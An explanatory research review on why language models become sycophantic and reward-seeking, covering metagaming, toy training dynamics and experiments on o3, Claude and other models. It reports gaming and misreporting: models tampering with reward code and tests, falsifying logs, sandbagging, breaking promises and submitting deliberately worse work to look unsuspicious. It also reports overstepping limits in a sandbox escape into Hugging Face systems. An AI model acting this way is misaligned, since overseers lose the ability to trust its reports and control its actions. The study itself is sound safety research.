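Much of the evidence looks contradictory unless sycophancy is treated as several behaviours. Yang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning made models more agreeable about opinions and advice but less likely to give way under pushback. Even within the advice test, base models already accepted doubtful premises at high rates, while validation of the user's feelings rose sharply during fine-tuning. Gupta and colleagues found that the internal directions for different cues overlapped more in some models than in others. In Llama, the directions for following a user's suggestion and for sticking to an answer falsely attributed to the model were partly opposed.

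The best explanation of why models defer to claims in the prompt starts with text prediction. People's claims in pretraining text are often informative, and experts' claims more so, so using them as evidence helps a network predict the text. Reinforcement in the strict sense can't be the cause, because the habit forms in pretraining. Selection applies only in the broad sense that using such claims lowered the prediction error. A copying mechanism that uses few resources may account for part of the effect, but nobody has compared its resource use with that of a mechanism that answers correctly.

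Models most likely learn emotional validation and indirect advice by imitating fine-tuning examples, since both habits increase sharply during fine-tuning. Later rewards can strengthen or weaken them. Shapira and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that reward gaps determine the direction of this change when a system chooses among responses the model already produces. The GPT-4o episode is consistent with this, although OpenAI's evidence is much less controlled.

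Giving in to objections has more than one cause. It appears after supervised fine-tuning in some model families, and Blank and colleagues showed, by swapping labels, that preference training can then multiply it or nearly remove it. A selection explanation based only on rewarded examples of giving in would miss the cause in OLMo 3. A reinforcement explanation has the same problem, and DPO also doesn't sample the model's own responses. The contrast between the two teachers, together with the way the network generalises from it, explains the result.

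The details of training therefore matter more than whether it includes human preferences. Yao and colleagues list three things a well-trained model should do: keep a firmly held answer when the user objects without giving a reason, give more weight to a credible source than to a discredited one, and give way less when it is more certain. None of their 13 models did all three, but each behaviour appeared in at least one. When a user named a wrong alternative after the model had answered, OLMo 2 gave up all of its most firmly held answers, while Qwen2.5's chatbot gave up only about a quarter.

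## Why models come to seek reward

A sycophantic chatbot can please its raters without representing that they exist, whereas a reward-seeking model works out what the grader will reward and acts on that. The difference shows when the model's beliefs about the grader change, because a reward-seeker's behaviour should change with them.

### Three meanings of "reward hacking"

A coding agent that writes a special case to pass a faulty test is engaging in specification gaming, which may be just a habit. Another agent might reason about the grader, for example by guessing that hidden tests will run after it submits its code. It need not cheat, and may even follow a rule more strictly because it suspects that someone is checking. A third agent might value the reward signal itself, and would overwrite its reward value instead of writing the code if it could.

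Since 2016, researchers have used "reward hacking" for both specification gaming and valuing the reward signal. Reasoning about the grader got its own name only in March 2026, when Bronson Schoen of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI called it "metagaming" in a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog. They define it as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario described in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) adds a condition about behaviour, calling a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. This definition covers a model that satisfies an accurate grader on purpose, even if it never cheats, but not one that always skips difficult tests out of habit, however much reward it gets.

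Their definition deliberately leaves open why the model wants the grader's approval. The model might value approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining. Its written reasoning often doesn't show which. Turner points out that "To get higher reward, I should do X" has at least four readings. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating how AI systems talk in its training text, treating reward as a means to another goal, or valuing reward itself.

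### An early test of reward tampering

The tampering experiment that Turner cites comes from Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). The researchers trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks that it could game in ways that ranged from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that calculated its own reward. The model edited that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also altered the tests that might have revealed the edit. A model without the earlier training never edited the reward code in 100,000 trials.

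The low rate supports Turner's view, but the comparison also shows that rewarding small exploits can lead to tampering that training never rewarded. Both models are now old, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

### A toy model of how reward-seeking could spread

Reward-seeking could be useful in almost any training environment, whereas a trick for one kind of puzzle is useful only there. *Physics of RL*, a post by one of the researchers behind OpenAI and Apollo Research's work on scheming, turns this intuition into a small mathematical model. It sorts rollouts in each environment into those where the model reasons about getting reward and those where it doesn't. If the first kind makes up a share $p$ of the rollouts, the expected reward is

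$$\bar R = p\,r + (1-p)\,l.$$

Here $r$, which the post calls the reward-seeking skill, is the average reward of the reward-seeking rollouts. The local skill $l$ is the average reward of the other rollouts, which rely on habits suited to that environment.

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, so each can be the sigmoid of an adjustable number: $p=\sigma(z)$, $r=\sigma(x)$ and $l=\sigma(y)$. If training moves each number along the slope of expected reward, then

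$$\dot z = \alpha_z\,p(1-p)(r-l),\qquad \dot x=\alpha_x\,p\,r(1-r),\qquad \dot y=\alpha_y\,(1-p)\,l(1-l).$$

A dot means the rate of change, and each $\alpha$ is a "learnability", which sets how fast its quantity improves. In the second and third equations, skills improve through practice, so the reward-seeking skill improves only when the model seeks reward, and the local skill only when it doesn't.

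With one environment, reward-seeking can win over local habits if it starts with a higher reward and the habits don't improve too quickly. It can also win if it starts with the same reward and improves faster.

More environments matter because of transfer. Suppose there are $N$ similar environments, and a fraction $c$ of what the model learns in one carries over to each of the others. The effective learnability is then

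$$\alpha\,[1+(N-1)c].$$

If reward-seeking transfers perfectly, its learnability is $N$ times as large. If local habits don't transfer at all, theirs stays the same.

In a hypothetical run, reward-seeking starts at 1 per cent of rollouts and has a skill of 0.8, compared with a local skill of 0.2. Every $\alpha$ is 1, and only reward-seeking and its skill transfer between environments.

| Environments | What happens to the share of reward-seeking rollouts |
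|---|---|
| 1 | Peaks at 1.04%, then falls |
| 10 | Peaks at about 1.7%, then falls |
| 100 | Passes 50% after about 1.8 units of training time and 99% after about 3.3 |

With one environment, the model almost always practises its local habits, which overtake the reward-seeking skill before reward-seeking becomes common. With 100 environments, reward-seeking grows so quickly that the local habits have barely improved by the time it takes over. After that, the model almost never practises them.

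When reward-seeking is rare, the outcome in this example depends only on $N$ multiplied by the starting share, so a share ten times smaller needs about ten times as many environments for the same outcome. *Physics of RL* finds a similar pattern in its simulations. As the starting probability falls, the number of environments needed for reward-seeking to win rises in a roughly straight line on a logarithmic plot.

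All three explanations appear in these equations. The difference $r-l$ represents selection, since reward-seeking spreads when it earns more than the alternative. The factor $p(1-p)$ and the practice terms represent reinforcement, since rare behaviour gets few updates. Learnability and transfer belong to efficiency, meaning how easily a network learns something. An argument that uses only one of the three explanations can go wrong. In the run above, reward-seeking always starts with the same large advantage in reward but loses in two cases out of three.

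The example favours reward-seeking by assuming that the model can guess what the grader wants and that the skill of satisfying graders transfers perfectly. In practice, knowing that a grader wants a correct proof doesn't help much without the ability to write one. One reader of the post suggested that if reward-seeking depends on local skill in this way, its extra reasoning may not be worthwhile. The post also assumes that progress in one skill never helps the other, which it calls probably quite unrealistic. According to the post, reward-seeking would be easier to reach if local skill improved the reward-seeking skill.

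The model also treats every rollout as either reward-seeking or not, adds transfers between environments linearly, and lets both approaches reach a perfect score. Nobody has measured its quantities in a real training run. The post proposes measuring them in small experiments, by giving models a known advantage from reward-seeking and checking whether varied training then needs a smaller starting share of reward-seeking rollouts.

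Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines how a model's starting point affects training within a single environment. Suppose honest attempts at a task succeed 80 per cent of the time and cheating always works. If cheating is rare enough at the start, the model first learns to do the task honestly, but enough further training still leads it to cheat. With small batches of rollouts, runs from the same starting point can end differently, because an early lucky sample of cheating may be enough to push one of them towards cheating.

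Geodesic also considers two motives that produce identical behaviour in training. As with two equally good answers, the one that is more common at the start tends to win. The training curves look the same either way, and the model's behaviour reveals the difference only outside training.

### Reasoning about graders in o3

The most detailed public evidence comes from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In a 2025 paper on training models not to scheme, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research compared versions of o3 saved during a stretch of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. This training came before any safety training and included no alignment tests. Over the stretch, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

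Schoen and Nitishinskaya later found that broader reasoning about grading and oversight increased on both capability and alignment tests. In a test where the model could falsify safety logs, such reasoning became steadily more common while the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise. The model also searched its environment more often for a grader it assumed was there.

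Successful cheating stayed very rare throughout the training studied. The model also showed none of the broad misconduct that Anthropic found after training models on exploitable tests. So reasoning about graders can become more common without frequent successful cheating to reinforce it. When its instructions are vague, a model might earn reward by guessing what a hidden test checks, without breaking any rule.

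Thinking more about grading did not reliably make the model behave better or worse. In a test where it could hide its desire for power from a safety board, it considered a growing range of ideas about what the test rewarded, but its rate of misconduct was about the same at the end as at the start.

Later alignment training had uneven effects. The table compares the last version from the capabilities training with the released o3.

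| Test | Reasoning about grading or oversight | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose to avoid restrictions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | not given |

The fall in the first row could mean that the model learned to behave well for better reasons, or that it stopped writing down its thoughts about grading. The researchers say they can't yet tell which.

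*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reduces the conflict between instructions and reward to a choice of number. The prompt asks for one kind of number, such as an odd one, but also contains a field hinting that the opposite kind earns reward. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early version or the released model did. It did so less often when the field had a name such as "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't simply following any hint it saw. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt described doing so as misaligned.

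The researchers also told the model that a person would review its reasoning if it disobeyed the user. It still followed the hint some of the time, in some cases after deciding that the threat was a bluff. One reader argued that a model with a hidden long-term plan would not give itself away so easily, so the result suggested a simple desire for reward. One of the researchers disagreed, saying that the model might have judged that a small offence would not lead to serious retraining, and that its reasoning was too tangled to show its motive.

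### Changing what a model believes the grader wants

A capable model that sees a grader's preference in its prompt may recognise a test and act on what it thinks the testers want. Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented news articles, training manuals and company memos, with about 4,600 documents for each belief. The documents describe what a grader rewards but never show an AI system obeying it, so the model can't learn to obey by copying an example.

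A single belief would not be enough. If a model learns that graders reward a certain coding style and adopts it, the model may have concluded that users like that style too. The researchers therefore gave each model two opposing beliefs, for example that the grader rewards single quotation marks while users prefer double ones. They trained a second copy on the reverse and compared the two. If $R_1$ is the rate of single quotation marks when the grader wants them, and $R_2$ is the rate when the grader wants double ones, the measure is

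$$\Delta=\operatorname{logit}R_1-\operatorname{logit}R_2,\qquad \operatorname{logit}R=\log\frac{R}{1-R}.$$

A positive value means the model follows the grader's preference. The logarithm keeps the measure sensitive to changes when a behaviour is already very common or very rare.

They applied this to four versions of o3 from the same capabilities training, using three matters of coding style and 14 coding tests. On average, the models followed the grader more as training went on, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little. This counts against the idea that later versions simply absorbed the documents better, because that should have widened every gap. But the rise was clear on only some of the tests.

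The same method works for honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then can't finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

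On the logarithmic scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late version broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as when it believed the grader wanted the task finished. Perhaps it already expected graders to reward completion, in which case only the new belief about honesty changed its behaviour. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

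Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, both of which had learned to edit the test files. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader's coding style by an average of 33 percentage points before that training and 86 points afterwards. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models had learned something broader than one exploit.

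To check that the method doesn't find reward-seeking in every model, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model leaned towards the grader and this version had learned its new preference least well of the three.

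This is the best evidence so far that beliefs about a grader cause some of a model's behaviour, because the comparison changes those beliefs and little else. It is weaker evidence about why training made the behaviour depend on those beliefs. The rise over time comes from one training run, with no second run that used different graders or a different variety of tasks. The method also took a lot of adjustment to work, so a model that shows no gap might still be a reward-seeker.

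### Whether anything has met Turner's predictions

Turner predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimiser, and he has set out what would disprove this. His first test requires a published result that meets three conditions. The model must choose getting more reward over finishing the task when it can't do both, more than 70 per cent of the time and in varied settings. The behaviour must come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or examples of doing so. And the model must try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

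The second test requires all of this and evidence that the model isn't acting out a stereotype. That evidence could be that the result also appears in a model that wasn't trained on text about AI, or that it persists after stereotypes about AI behaving badly are removed. It could also be a credible analysis that traces the result to reinforcement learning alone.

No published result appears to have met the first test, so none has met the second. The late version of o3 exceeded 70 per cent when it broke its promise, but it did so to finish the task and did not alter its reward. The number game comes closer, because following the hint means failing the user's request. But it is a single artificial setting, and choosing a number doesn't alter the reward signal.

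In July 2026, models trying to solve cybersecurity tests escaped an isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI describes this as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests, which makes it extreme specification gaming on Turner's definition, rather than reward seeking.

Turner's tests are very strict because they require a model to influence the reward signal. A model could do whatever it thought the grader wanted in every situation, however much this harmed its users, and still fail them if it left the scoring alone. His predictions can therefore hold even if reward-seeking, as Højmark and colleagues define it, becomes common.

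### Reward-seeking in training and in ordinary use

Højmark and colleagues summarise several related findings about Claude from Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports that it publishes with new models. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and shaped their answers to suit. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity also found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. A Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

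Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's internal activity distinguished environments that were easy to exploit from those that weren't, and that this distinction grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. This supports the selection explanation because it shows that the representation helped the model earn reward. However, the changes in behaviour were mostly in style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no sharp rise in misconduct.

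If training produced models that sought reward everywhere, they would probably be unpleasant to work with. They would treat every request as a test and waste much of their time looking for an answer key that doesn't exist. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same set-up. But in *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, nostalgebraist reports using the same model almost every day without seeing it cheat.

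nostalgebraist separates "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". A reflex stays the same when the evidence changes. For example, a model may keep using a stock phrase that some grader once liked, even after the user has said that it is annoying. Flexible pursuit adapts, as when a model tries one exploit, sees it fail and looks for another. nostalgebraist thinks that the bad habits people meet in everyday use are nearly all reflexes, and that flexible pursuit appears mainly when a task looks graded.

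A researcher who had worked on the o3 studies replied that models do cheat fairly regularly in everyday coding, and that one person's experience shouldn't count for so much. Another reader thought the length of a task mattered more than whether it looked graded. They saw little trouble when they gave a model frequent instructions, but found disabled tests and hard-coded answers after letting it work alone for hours.

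The two sides agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. nostalgebraist accepts that models adapt to their beliefs about graders in some settings, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as varying with the setting. The reinforcement explanation predicts this variation, since updates strengthen thoughts about graders in the contexts where those thoughts led to reward. The toy model also allows for it, if reward-seeking transfers easily between coding exercises but poorly from coding to conversation.

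### What models have read about AI

A rival explanation is that models learn to seek reward from the stereotype, found in training text, that advanced AI systems want it. Reinforcement learning would then only have to make a model more likely to see itself as an advanced AI, and would not have to reward any thoughts about reward.

The vocabulary of o3 gives some support to both sides. In the alignment tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, the model mentioned "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", and used the word for almost anything to do with deception or AI safety. It must have learned the name of Redwood Research from text. But as training went on, words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" came to refer more often to outside oversight. This looks less like a stereotype copied from the web, since the researchers had to read many transcripts to notice it.

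The changes over o3's training are harder for the text account to explain. Both versions started from the same pretraining text, yet the later one responded far more strongly to beliefs about the grader. The text can still explain why the model had a concept of a grader. Someone who favours the text account could also say that reinforcement learning gradually brought out a character the model had already learned in pretraining.

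A proper test would start with two base models, one trained on ordinary text and the other on text without discussion of AI training or misbehaving AI. Both would then go through the same reinforcement learning. If the stereotype is the main cause, only the first model should become a reward-seeker. If reinforcement is enough, the second should become one too, though perhaps later, because it would first have to learn that it was being graded. Researchers would also need to test both models before reinforcement learning, in case the first already sought reward. No published study appears to have done this with large models.

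The two accounts can also be combined. In the toy model, text would raise the starting share of reward-seeking rollouts, and reinforcement would determine whether that share grew. In the example with 10 environments, a starting share of 10 per cent instead of 1 would probably be enough for reward-seeking to take over. Filtering the text might then prevent reward-seeking, even though reinforcement would be the main cause of its spread.

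### When reward and the task come apart

Suppose a model has learned to code in environments where every test was correct. It is then given a test that checks for the wrong answer, and has to choose between passing the test and writing the code the user wants.

Both motives earned the same reward in training, so the selection explanation cannot predict from reward alone which one the model would learn. If some of the training tests had been wrong, the explanation would predict a shift towards passing the tests, but not whether the model had learned a general interest in reward or a narrow habit of passing tests.

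According to the efficiency explanation, even perfect graders could produce a reward-seeker. One motive that works in a thousand environments may be easier to learn than a thousand separate habits, and a model that learned that motive would then pass the faulty test. If so, a model trained on a single kind of task should be less likely to seek reward than one trained on many, even if both receive the same number of updates. But an aim such as doing what the user wants is also general. Efficiency favours reward-seeking over that aim only if working out what the grader will reward is easier, or transfers better, than working out what the user wants.

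Under the reinforcement explanation, the model's behaviour depends on what it thought about in its successful rollouts. A model that often thought about graders before it earned reward should tend to pass the faulty test, while one that mostly thought about the user's request should tend to write the right code, even if both earned identical rewards. The two kinds of thought may also have been more common in different settings, so the same model could write code to pass the test in a coding exercise but do what the user wants in a conversation.

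The results for o3 don't show which of these predictions is right, because nobody separately varied the accuracy of the graders, the range of tasks or the content of the rollouts. Successful cheating was rare during o3's training, which suggests that reward-seeking can develop without many rewarded cheats. That fits the efficiency and reinforcement explanations, but selection can also explain it if guessing what the grader would reward helped with honest work.

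Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by repeating a training run and discarding every rollout in which the model reasons about its grader. If reinforcing such thoughts causes reward seeking, the model should become much less sensitive to beliefs about what graders reward. The filter would have to cover thoughts that the model doesn't write down, but Anthropic's finding about Claude Opus 4.8 suggests that a filter based on written reasoning would miss some of them.
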